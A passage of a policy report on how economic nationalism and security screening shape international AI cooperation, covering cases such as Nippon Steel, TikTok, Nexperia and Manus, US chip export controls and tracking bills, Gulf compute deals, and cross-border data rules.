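In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy Pittsburgh-based U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. *Japan Attempts to Revive an American Industrial Icon* (Davis, 2026) describes how leaders of the steelworkers' union, a rival American bidder and the Biden administration all tried to stop the sale. Pennsylvania was a decisive state in the 2024 election, and Biden and Trump both opposed the sale during the campaign. Many workers and mayors around the mills supported it because Nippon Steel promised to invest in ageing plants.

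The members of CFIUS could not agree on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel and passed the case to Biden, who blocked it in January 2025. Trump ordered a new review and approved a revised deal that June. Nippon Steel had to promise about $11 billion of investment and give the government a "golden share", which lets it veto moving U.S. Steel's headquarters out of Pittsburgh, changing the company's name or sending production abroad.

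The company has since been investing the money it promised. Davis reports that Japanese engineers are modernising a mill near Pittsburgh that had seemed close to shutting two years earlier. But the government's new role has caused problems. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) describes how the security agreement complicated the union's 2026 contract talks. *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* (Noah, 2026) argues that the golden share put Trump in a difficult position.

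Trump accommodated the objection that foreigners would control U.S. Steel, an American symbol, by keeping its name and its American headquarters and giving the US government a veto. His reputation for nationalism probably made that compromise easier for him than for Biden, who needed the support of the union's leaders. Kirkland & Ellis warns against treating the case as a template, since few deals involve two presidents, a lawsuit and an election.

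### TikTok

The Chinese company ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without filing for review and merged it into TikTok. Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the American business in 2020, but the government never enforced the order. TikTok then offered to accept conditions, including storing American users' data with the American company Oracle. Officials were not satisfied, and in 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it.

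Pew Research Center surveys found that public support for banning TikTok fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, months after large majorities in both parties had voted for a law to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Trump also changed his mind. After returning to office, he repeatedly delayed enforcement while his officials negotiated with Beijing.

The Chinese government also had a veto, because in 2020 it had added recommendation algorithms, the software that picks each user's next video, to its list of controlled exports. The sale closed in January 2026 with a compromise under which ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the new American company. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX lead that company, and ByteDance keeps just under 20% of it. If a president less trusted by nationalists had agreed to ByteDance's continuing role, opponents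 could easily have attacked it as surrender.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019, before the Netherlands had a general screening law. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister therefore used a 1952 emergency law on the supply of goods, which let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that Nexperia would move technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder, as Nexperia's chief executive.

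China's commerce ministry responded in October 2025 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finishes most of the company's chips. Carmakers in several countries warned that they would have to stop production. The Dutch minister suspended his order in November, after China began allowing shipments again, but the court's measures stayed in force.

Control of Nexperia is still in dispute a year later. In September 2026, a court in Dongguan froze about 2.1 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) in assets belonging to Nexperia and a related firm, which gave Wingtech new leverage, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026). In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). The Amsterdam court then ordered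 Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling "has no legal effect within China", according to the state-run Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

Each court can control only the assets on its own territory, so Nexperia's Chinese operations are separating from the rest of the company. Officials appointed by the Dutch court are looking for investors and deny that they plan to divide Nexperia, but Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

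Strategic distrust and pressure from an ally explain the intervention in Nexperia better than nationalist backlash does. The minister acted before the public knew about the dispute, and Dutch court papers showed that American officials had pressed for a new chief executive at Nexperia as a condition of exempting it from export controls on Wingtech.

### Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its makers started in China. After an American venture firm led a $75 million investment in 2025, they closed their Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved the company to Singapore. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

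In the spring of 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that handles investment reviews, ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) attributes the order to a wish to keep AI talent and intellectual property out of American hands. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus announced that it would be independent again, which China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls a rare unwinding of a high-profile technology deal.

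The order on Meta's purchase of Manus shows that foreign investment review can reach a completed deal, even for a company that was by then based in Singapore. Outsiders cannot tell whether the regulators who issued it also worried about looking weak. Shortly afterward, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin an AI dialogue, so the ownership dispute did not prevent talks about AI accidents.

### Security judgement or backlash?

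Officials who run these systems would say that they assess danger and ignore the shouting. The figures mostly support them. CFIUS gives the outcomes of full notices from 2022 to 2024:

| Outcome | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| Cleared without conditions | 82% |
| Cleared with conditions | 13% |
| Withdrawn, and the deal abandoned | 5% |
| Referred to the president | 0.3% |

Few voters hear of these cases. Nine of the 11 deals that presidents have blocked had buyers with Chinese owners or backers, and most concerned semiconductors, software or other specialised businesses with little public following. A committee that responded to public anger would probably refuse more deals and target better-known companies.

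The refusal rate understates the effect of opposition, however, because companies that expect a refusal don't make an offer. Public hostility may deter them as much as the legal test does. Political opposition also seems to matter more in the famous cases than in routine ones. Security officials had cleared the Dubai Ports World deal before the public backlash against it. Two presidents reached opposite decisions on Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel within six months, although Japan was an American ally throughout, and the conditions of the final approval protected U.S. Steel's name and its headquarters in Pittsburgh.

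In *The Political Economy of Inward FDI Flows*, Tingley, Xu and colleagues found that politicians were more likely to oppose Chinese attempts to buy American companies in security-sensitive industries, but also in economically distressed industries and in sectors where China restricted American investors. Security concerns therefore explain only part of the opposition.

Backlash seems to matter mainly because it shapes the laws that officials later apply with little publicity, and because it can dominate a single case that becomes a national symbol. A joint AI project with China would be far more likely to become such a symbol than the purchase of an audiovisual supplier.

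### What screening means for AI cooperation

Foreign investors in AI companies already face investment screening. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis expects advanced chips and AI infrastructure, including data centres, to attract disproportionate attention from reviewers. A government that wanted to buy a stake in a foreign laboratory to support safety research would have to pass the same test as one that wanted to steal the laboratory's models.

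Whether investment screening covers a jointly owned testing or verification site is harder to determine, because it depends on who runs the site and where it is. If two governments set up a laboratory by treaty and staffed it with officials, CFIUS might have no American business to review. If an American developer and a Chinese institute formed a company to run the laboratory in the United States, or leased land near a listed military base, CFIUS could review the arrangement. The Manus order suggests that Chinese reviewers could claim similar authority over any Chinese technology in the laboratory.

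The usual conditions would then work against the site's purpose. Requiring foreigners to get a security officer's approval before each visit makes sense for investors, but it would prevent inspectors from catching a host that is hiding something.

Even so, screening offers a useful model because officials can use conditions to approve some deals they would otherwise refuse. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 15 notices with conditions, while presidents blocked two deals. It monitored 234 agreements containing such conditions, in some cases through outside monitors and visits to the companies. Officials are thus verifying promises inside sensitive firms with almost no publicity. Governments could use the same tools for AI. For example, a foreign partner might receive test results without access to model weights, or fund a laboratory while an approved proxy voted on its behalf.

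The model has weaknesses that a rival would notice. The committee made 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 the year before, a drop that Kirkland & Ellis link to gaps in government funding. TikTok offered conditions but still faced a forced sale. Such conditions also bind foreigners to the host government, whereas a safety agreement would have to bind the host's own companies as well. Giving each government a golden share in a joint testing centre might reassure nationalists on both sides, but it would also let either government veto a test likely to embarrass it.

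## Chip sales and data centres abroad

Governments already trade in the chips that run AI, and in Washington these sales have met far more organised opposition than the incident channel with China has. Governments have not yet built a joint AI testing site that nationalists could oppose.

### Why chips matter so much

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. People can copy a trained model or a research idea in minutes, but chips have to be physically shipped across borders. A government can therefore count them, block their sale or offer to allow more, which makes them Washington's most useful bargaining tool in talks about AI.

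Chips are also an effective symbol because selling a rival the machines it needs to catch up is easier for voters to understand than a testing protocol. An offer to sell chips can therefore look like surrender in Washington. Chinese officials treat Nvidia's dominance as a measure of how much their country still depends on foreigners, so the same offer can look like a trap in Beijing.

### The H20 and the H200

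Nvidia designed the H20, a chip less powerful than its best, for sale in China within the export limits that the United States tightened in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the chip to China, and Nvidia expected the requirement to cost it up to $5.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July, and American officials linked the reversal to trade talks in which China had agreed to resume exports of rare earths. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

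China then bought very few of the chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that China was not getting even America's third-best product. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting and that it helped persuade regulators to discourage purchases. The regulators also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so they might have done so anyway. Still, Lutnick's attempt to defend the sale to sceptical Americans made it harder for Chinese officials to accept.

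In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in return for a 25% share of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, as measured under American export rules. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the decision did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department reportedly issued some licences, but by May 2026 there were no reports of any H200 reaching China, because the Communist Party had restricted purchases.

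*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, though it still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips. *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia no longer forecasts any revenue in China from its data centre products.

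The United States had twice offered its main bargaining asset, once for minerals and once for money, without asking for anything on AI safety. By the spring of 2026, Trump's critics in Congress were also attacking sales that the Chinese government was blocking.

### Three bills and a crisis at Nvidia

Members of Congress had tried to limit the president's freedom to sell chips before. In 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final text. Its main sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, then proposed a stronger bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Senate's next defence bill included it and two related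 measures. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) describes the Chinese government's objection at the time.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure that stays in the text is almost certain to become law. Faisal describes the three measures as they stood in early December:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
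| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, after giving allies 150 days to align their own rules |

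Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). His resignation followed reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips.

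Both suspicions remain allegations. Huang told members of the House that he did not believe she was a spy and said that Nvidia had complied with export laws (Associated Press, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). He also denied sharing confidential information with her (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, 2026). Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days, following lobbying by Trump, who said the government had found no evidence that Huang had broken the law. The Justice Department and the board are still investigating.

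Some effects on policy are documented. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Chinese AI companies, expecting tighter rules, tried to rent Nvidia-powered computing outside China. Later that month the US government blacklisted Megaspeed. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal calls him the last legislator whose approval the measures needed. Scott gave it shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang, who acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. As of early December, Congress had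 not held its final vote on the defence bill.

These restrictions were already in the Senate bill four months before the scandal, but the scandal may have weakened Nvidia's opposition to them. In 2025, Nvidia's lobbying removed a similar measure that had reached the same stage. This time Nvidia had far less influence, and Huang told senators that he supported Banks's bill.

The motive seems to be strategic distrust among legislators of both parties more than a revolt by voters. During Xi's visit in September, leading Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on export controls, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. Most Americans also support controls. In the Reagan National Defense Survey, published on 3 December, 57% favoured strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican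 Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

There is no sign that the scandal disrupted the talks on AI safety. Before the Shenzhen summit, American officials said Trump would not raise Nvidia with Xi (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*), and at the summit the two leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The larger effect would come later, if the AI Overwatch Act passes in December 2026. No president could then offer Beijing Blackwell chips until at least mid-2028, and Congress could block sales of other advanced chips that a president can now license alone.

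### The Gulf agreements

The Biden administration's last major chip rule would have capped sales to most of the world, including the Gulf states. Trump's officials withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. That week Trump toured the Gulf and announced two very large compute deals.

In the United Arab Emirates, the Abu Dhabi company G42 would build a campus drawing up to five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. OpenAI and other American companies would use part of it. Under preliminary terms reported at the time, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth of them would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain planned to buy several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

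Critics in Congress made two nationalist arguments. The first was that the chips would end up helping China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the company had used Huawei equipment and promised to remove it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, warned that selling to the Gulf without new safeguards would give the Chinese Communist Party an opening, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, made a similar complaint. The second argument was that the United States was moving a national asset abroad, since American data centres could have used the chips sent to Abu Dhabi.

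Democrats also alleged corruption. Shortly before the chip agreement, an Emirati state-backed fund had used $2 billion of a digital currency issued by the Trump family's crypto company to make an investment. The White House denied any connection between the investment and the agreement.

The critics had little power to stop the deals, because chip sales need licences from the Commerce Department, not a vote in Congress. But the first approvals were for far fewer chips than had been announced. In November 2025 the department authorised up to 35,000 Blackwell-class chips each for G42 and Humain, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. The preliminary terms would have given G42 100,000 a year, so the approval covered about a third of one year's supply.

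Criticism in Congress was one cause of the delay. Another was the administration's own bargaining, as Lutnick reportedly held back licences until the Emirates moved ahead with investments they had promised in the United States. The conditions on the sales matter more for AI safety than the number of chips. In return for chips, two foreign companies accepted outside checks on how they run their data centres, something no government has yet accepted in an AI safety agreement.

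### Sovereign AI in Europe and India

Buyers of foreign computing have their own nationalist worries. Sovereign AI means AI that a country can build and run on computers, data and models under its own control. Its supporters fear that a foreign government could order a supplier to switch off a service or hand over data.

Europeans who want to rely less on American technology often cite the case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. After Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor in February 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities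 without France's consent.

The European Commission has promised €20 billion towards up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Money, energy and reliance on American chips limit how independent Europe can become. The French AI company Mistral, the best-known European alternative to the American developers, announced in 2025 that its new computing service would start with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Europeans would own and run such a centre, but American export controls could still stop it from getting more chips.

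India had a similar shock in July 2025. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, and Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. The refiner went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Nayara had broken no Indian law, so even people with no interest in AI used the case to argue for domestic technology.

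The Indian government approved an AI programme in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. It rents out more than 38,000 chips at subsidised prices and pays Indian companies such as Sarvam AI to build models in Indian languages. Narendra Modi, the prime minister, urged Indians to buy Indian-made goods after Trump raised tariffs on India to 50% in August 2025. But India also welcomed Google's plan to spend $15 billion on an AI hub in the south of the country, and joined the US-led Pax Silica in February 2026. Both India and the European Union want to keep buying American chips while owning more of the technology and infrastructure around them.

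Most of this pressure comes from governments and companies, so it only partly fits the definition of nationalist backlash, but it could still complicate AI safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that concentrating computing power in a few countries makes verification easier, because fewer governments have to take part. Each sovereign data centre large enough to train a frontier model adds another government whose consent an agreement would need.

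### China's draft controls

China has begun to restrict its own AI exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and large computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

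The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft also resembles earlier Chinese decisions that kept TikTok's algorithm and the Manus agent from coming under American control. The draft gives Beijing something to trade in future technology negotiations, so it need not rely only on asking the United States for concessions.

The exemptions suggest that the ministry cares more about losing control of models than about foreigners using them. A foreign AI safety institute could probably still test a restricted Chinese model by sending it questions over the internet. But running the model on the institute's own machines, which allows much deeper tests, could require a Chinese licence.

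### Location checks and the word "backdoor"

Controls on chips are hard to enforce once the chips have left the country. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening enforcement.

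One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a question and receives the answer two milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 300 kilometres. If the chip were in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 25 milliseconds. A delayed answer can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

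The chip also has to prove its identity by signing the answer with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the main weakness. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small device in Singapore to answer in place of a chip in Shanghai.

In May 2025 members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act to require such checks. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who backed it, also wanted to stop chips from starting up if their owner lacked a proper licence. Two weeks after the administration allowed H20 sales that July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk that the chip contained "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to get into it. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and American experts' claims that the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was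 ready. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

An American proposal to stop chip smuggling gave China a reason to refuse legal sales. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or "kill switch" and argued that adding one would help hackers. But state-linked media in China called the H20 unsafe, and officials pressed companies to justify buying it.

The accusation suited Beijing, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, but it was not absurd. A location check only reveals roughly where a chip is, whereas Foster's second idea would have let someone other than the owner control whether the chip worked. People who heard about both at once had little reason to distinguish between them.

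American companies have also been unclear about whether chips can be tracked. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November, with the bill close to passing, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can track the chips for US government audits.

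The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead of signals from the chip, and would give the Commerce Department a year to impose a requirement (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the chips first. Nuclear inspectors deal with that problem by arriving at short notice, but a suspicious host government is least likely to allow that kind of visit.

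The dispute matters for AI safety because a treaty limiting frontier models would probably rely on the same techniques. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, attached to each AI chip, that could help detect such runs. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it can exchange data with, and its casing could destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. A Chinese official who objected to location tracking would see this as a much worse backdoor. American officials would probably say the same about a processor designed by a Chinese company.

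Such hardware therefore has little chance of acceptance if one side designs it and holds the keys. A workable version would need both governments to examine the design, and would have to apply to chips in both countries, including Chinese-made chips, which American export rules cannot cover. Washington may be making that harder by introducing the technology as a means of policing China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", a rule that would not apply to chips that stay in the country.

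Scher and Thiergart note that human inspectors could replace much of the unproven hardware by counting chips, installing cameras and returning to check that nothing had moved. Governments could start inspections at once. They do not raise suspicions of hidden circuits, but they require foreigners to enter a rival's data centres, which nationalists can photograph and denounce more easily than hardware.

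### Chips for safety

The United States could offer China chips in exchange for restraint on dangerous AI. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes "chips for safety" as a deal in which Washington eases export controls and Beijing commits to stronger safety measures.

The case for it is that a combined deal can succeed where two separate ones would fail. With invented numbers:

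| | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese safety commitments alone | +3 | −1 |
| Easier chip sales alone | −2 | +3 |
| Both together | +1 | +2 |

Both countries would gain from the package, though China would refuse the first deal on its own and the United States would refuse the second. Supporters can add that selling China more American chips would slow the growth of Nvidia's Chinese rivals and leave Washington with more influence later. Huang has long made this argument, but Nvidia would profit from the sales. The Gulf agreements show that some buyers will accept security conditions to get chips.

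Singer thinks Washington should reject the bargain in 2026 as it did in 2024. He says the Geneva talks failed that year because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted. Since then, he argues, Chinese institutions have begun to take those risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for them. He argues that because managing the worst dangers is in China's own interest, the two governments can discuss how to test models without the US easing export controls in return.

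If that argument holds, China's −1 in the table becomes positive, perhaps +1. China would then accept safety commitments on their own, and the United States would get +3 instead of the +1 from the package. The argument is strongest for undemanding measures, such as comparing test methods. It is weaker for inspections or a limit on training, which would still be a considerable burden on China, and Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return.

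Timing is another problem, because a government can abandon a safety promise in a day but the chips it received keep working for years. If China took the chips and then broke its promise, the United States would be left with a payoff of −2 and could not get the chips back. Better verification would reduce that risk, but the backdoor dispute has made one of the main verification tools suspect.

The H200 affair also casts doubt on how much Beijing would concede in exchange for chips. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips, since they are trying to rent them abroad, but their government declined to let them buy the H200s on offer. Beijing might be more interested in Blackwell chips, but the AI Overwatch Act would prevent a president from approving their sale.

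Leasing would solve part of the timing problem. An American company could rent Chinese users computing time in a data centre outside China and cut them off if Beijing broke the agreement. The act's limits on remote access would probably block such leases too, unless Congress wrote an exception for a safety agreement with China.

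## Sharing data, models and test results across borders

Safety cooperation would mostly require governments to share information rather than chips, and they can't take information back once they have shared it. Suppose someone used an American model to break into a hospital network in Seoul. Korean officials would want to know how the attack worked, how the developer tested the model and what the results were. They might ask to test the model themselves, and their evidence would include patients' records.

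| What governments would share | Who could object | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Developers, security agencies | A report can reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed |
| Test methods | Intelligence agencies, developers | A method that brings out a dangerous ability can help a rival use it |
| Test results | The developer's government, nationalist politicians | A bad result embarrasses a national champion and may guide attackers |
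| Access to models | Export control officials, developers, nationalists | Foreigners could steal the model or find its flaws first |
| Personal or sensitive data | Courts, privacy regulators, security agencies | A foreign state could read citizens' records |

People with no nationalist views could make most of these objections, and some would come up even between close allies.

### Which work is safest to share with a rival

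Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compare four areas of technical work in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Verification research looks for ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are written standards and procedures. Infrastructure means shared software or computers for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do. For each area, the researchers consider whether cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

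| | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposed secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Unlikely | Small, if limited to checking known claims | Possible, for example about data centre security | Hidden backdoors |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the topic | Little, though a country can push standards that favour it |
| Infrastructure | Possible | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Tampering and misuse |
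| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Real, for tests of dangerous abilities | Real, for hacking or weapons | Depends on how much access testers get |

They conclude that verification research and protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Evaluations are difficult because a good test of a dangerous ability has to get the best possible performance from the model, and the techniques for doing this, known as elicitation, also help anyone who wants to use the ability. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its answers on many tasks. A precise score for a dangerous skill would also show a rival's developers whether they were getting closer to it.

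The ranking rests on the researchers' judgement and compares only risks, so an area that is safe to share may also be one where sharing achieves little. It also leaves out domestic politics. Verification ranks as relatively low-risk, but China's internet regulator used American proposals for chip tracking as evidence of a possible backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that protocols could become more politicised than the other areas, because governments write them to influence behaviour.

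A shared definition of an AI incident is one protocol that would give opponents little to attack. Two governments could agree on it without showing each other any cases, and it would make their own records easier to compare. The US and China already have rules to draw on. GCSP notes that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights, and that Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting. In October 2026 Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The US-China incident channel would be more useful if both sides defined an incident the same way.

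Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States described to the Soviet Union the basic design of its Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons. Most AI safety techniques are harder to describe without revealing something about the systems they protect.

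Scientists face fewer obstacles than governments. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans, and it has remained first since. Most American papers on the subject still have no foreign co-author.

### Two European rulings and a third challenge

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet data the agency collected. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained that Facebook was sending his data to a country whose intelligence agencies could read it. His case reached the European Court of Justice, which in October 2015 struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement that let thousands of companies move personal data from the EU to the United States.

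Privacy Shield, the second arrangement for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States, lasted until July 2020, when the EU's Court of Justice struck it down. The court found that American law allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary, and that the official assigned to handle Europeans' complaints was no substitute for an independent court. The third arrangement, the 2023 Data Privacy Framework, relies on an order by Joe Biden that limited surveillance and created a special review court. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025, and appealed the following month.

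The rulings are mainly about privacy. The court has applied similar limits to European governments. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that made telephone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications, and in 2020 it restricted national rules of that kind in Britain, France and Belgium. Better American safeguards would satisfy the court, but not someone who objected to foreigners as such. American officials still had some reason to complain of a double standard, because national security is largely a matter for each EU country and the court can therefore examine American spying more freely than French spying.

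France had chosen Microsoft to host a national collection of health records for research, including research on AI. The 2020 ruling also gave supporters of French technology companies a legal argument for what they already wanted. After the ruling, the health minister promised to move the records within two years, but Microsoft still hosted them in 2025. Latombe is a prominent advocate of European digital sovereignty, although his lawsuit relied on privacy law.

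This matters for AI safety because a court can end a data agreement without any public anger. The third framework is fragile because, like some other commitments, it rests on a president's order. In January 2025 Trump removed the Democratic members of the board that oversees parts of the framework, leaving the board with too few members to act. The General Court did not consider the removals because it judged the framework on the facts of 2023. If reports shared under an AI incident agreement contained Europeans' medical records or private chatbot conversations, a new legal challenge could interrupt the agreement even though both governments wanted it to continue. Removing personal details before sending a report would avoid most of the problem.

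### American and Indian rules on data

Since April 2025, US Justice Department rules have barred Americans from selling or licensing large sets of sensitive personal data to buyers linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The limit is 100 people for genetic data and 10,000 for health data. The rules apply even if the data is anonymised or the people in it consent, although privacy laws usually treat either as a good reason to allow a transfer.

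The United States has no general federal privacy law, so companies can sell much of the same information to other Americans. The objection is to who receives the data. Biden ordered the restrictions in 2024, arguing among other things that rivals could use the data to improve their AI, and Trump's officials kept them. Both parties had already made a similar argument about TikTok. Strategic distrust explains the restrictions better than backlash does, since few voters had heard of them.

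The rules exempt official government business and transfers that certain international agreements require. The US government could therefore send the Chinese government data that an American laboratory could not license to a Chinese partner for testing a medical model.

India's data rules are more about domestic control. In 2018 its central bank ordered payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India, so that its supervisors would always have access to it. In 2021 the bank barred Mastercard, American Express and Diners Club from taking new customers until they complied. A government committee wanted to require companies to keep a copy of nearly all personal data in India, partly to give police access to it and to help an Indian AI industry grow.

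Mukesh Ambani, India's richest businessman, compared foreign control of Indian data to colonialism. The comparison also suited his company, Reliance, whose telecoms and internet businesses competed with American ones. But many foreign companies and Indian start-ups opposed the plan to require data storage in India because of its cost, and the privacy law that parliament passed in 2023 allows transfers except to countries the government names. That law also lets the government exempt its own agencies, which suggests that privacy was never the only purpose. The central bank still requires payment data to be stored in India, so investigators of AI-assisted bank fraud might have to work there.

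### A network of institutes

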